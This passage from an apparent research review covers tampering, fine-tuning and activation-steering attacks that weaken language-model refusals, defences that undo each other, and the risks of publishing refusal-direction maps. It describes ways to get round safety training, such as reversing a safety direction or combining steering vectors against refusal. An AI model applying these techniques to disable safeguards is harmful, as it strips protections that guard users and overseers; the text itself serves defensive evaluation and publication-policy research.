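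Fine-tuning gave the more cautious estimate. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and matched or beat private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. The correlations were also weaker for these private attacks, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text remained clear. A developer who wants a cautious estimate therefore has more reason to use fine-tuning than activation attacks, and fine-tuning does not require a sensitivity map.

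The 65 versions are also not fully independent, because nearly all were snapshots from eight training methods. In a separate jailbreaking test on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of ordinary text attacks, although tampering success did correlate with the success of a private multi-turn text attack. A model's weakness to activation attacks is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the model is weak to text attacks.

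Such tests also need to check that the tampered model still works. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's score for general knowledge and reasoning by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. One broad test can therefore catch most damage. The choice of harmfulness test matters more, because increases in harmfulness on their main test correlated only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other tests.

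### Services that let users steer

The provider of a steering service has the weights and can make a full map. A customer who can add vectors and read the replies can make only a rough one by trial and error. If the hosted model is also available for download, the customer could map a private copy and use the results on the service.

To help attackers, a sensitivity map would have to improve on the averaged random vectors of Korznikov and colleagues, which already work without access to weights or gradients. A good map might reasonably be expected to reduce the number of attempts, but this advantage has not been measured.

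The provider's advantage is better supported, because Li and Kasneci undid most or all of the safety loss from harmless steering vectors. They fitted their corrections at small steering strengths, where the model's response is nearly proportional to the strength. A provider would also have to test the larger strengths that customers can choose, because the response may change abruptly at the edge of an activation plateau.

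The vectors in these tests were not deliberate attacks, and a malicious customer might design one that survives the correction. Adding two approved vectors that each push slightly against refusal could also double the effect, so the provider would have to check the total push as well as each vector.

### Images and retrieved vectors

For systems that take in images or retrieved vectors, the advantages to attackers and defenders are inferred rather than measured. Someone with the weights of both the language model and the image encoder can map the whole system, but a user who can only upload images cannot. The operator of a retrieval system may control the inserted vectors without having the language model's weights.

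A map of the language model alone could be misleading because it leaves out the encoder. To a first approximation, the sensitivity to pixels depends on the product of two Jacobians:

J(total) = J(language model) × J(encoder)

Suppose the language model amplifies one direction tenfold, but a pixel change of length one moves the encoder's output by only 0.01 along it. The total effect is 0.1. If the model doubles another direction, and a pixel change of the same length moves the encoder's output by 0.5 along it, the total effect is 1, ten times as large.

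An attacker with the weights of both the image encoder and the language model could skip the map and optimise the image directly for the desired reply. A general map is more useful to a defender, who could use it to choose which inserted vectors to block or limit before anyone finds a particular attack. If two systems share an encoder, the encoder's part of the map would carry over, but the language model's part might not.

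### When one defence undoes another

Developers often add new defences to a model that already has some. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier protection survives. On six models, they applied one safety, privacy or fairness defence and then another, in 144 combinations. In 57 of these, the second defence reduced its own target risk but increased the risk that the first had reduced.

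They measured the loss as

share reversed = (rise in the first risk after the second defence) / (fall achieved by the first defence)

For example, if the first defence lowers a risk score from 50 to 30 and the second raises it to 40, the second has reversed half of the reduction.

Adversarial training on embeddings reversed 30% to 72% of the gain from one fairness method in all six models. A privacy method also reversed about 70% of the gain from earlier safety training in Gemma-2-2B, but the same combination made Gemma-7B safer. Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller conflicts may be due to chance.

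They then examined activations in 11 selected cases. To test whether a defence depended on a change along a particular direction, they restored the activation's earlier component along that direction and checked whether the risk increased. In some conflicts, the second defence had pushed the activations back along directions that the first one relied on. Penalising such reversals during training reduced the loss of earlier protection in six selected conflicts while keeping some benefit from the second defence.

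This is a measured benefit of tracking directions, although the method tracked only directions related to known risks and did not make a general sensitivity map. The result also suggests that a developer should redo any map after a major update, because directions that were safe to change before may no longer be safe.

### Whether to publish maps

The best argument for publishing is in the ethics statement of *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which defends releasing most of the study's edited models. Other people had already published versions of nine of the ten original models with weakened refusals. The study put its versions of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, behind an automatic approval step, and withheld its versions of Gemma-2-27B because of licence terms. The release also lets other researchers repeat the measurements and test defences on identical weights, which matters because some edited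 models behaved differently when the study rebuilt them on other hardware.

A sensitivity map is less immediately dangerous than a model that no longer refuses, so the argument applies more strongly to maps of the same open models. It does not apply to closed models, because outsiders have no comparable information about them.

Han and Takahashi warn that reversing the sign of their safety direction could weaken refusal, so they propose treating direction files as controlled objects and releasing them in stages after a misuse review. They accept that nobody can prevent such edits to open weights. Computing a direction for their smallest models took one or two minutes on a single GPU, so withholding the file would barely slow a capable attacker.

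Restraint in publishing makes more sense for a closed model with a steering service, because customers could immediately use a published direction that they could not compute themselves. The developer could instead publish its methods and overall results, such as how often pushes of different lengths stop a refusal, and let outside evaluators check the vectors privately. Neither the ethics statement nor Han and Takahashi discuss sensitivity maps specifically, so applying their arguments to maps is a matter of judgement.
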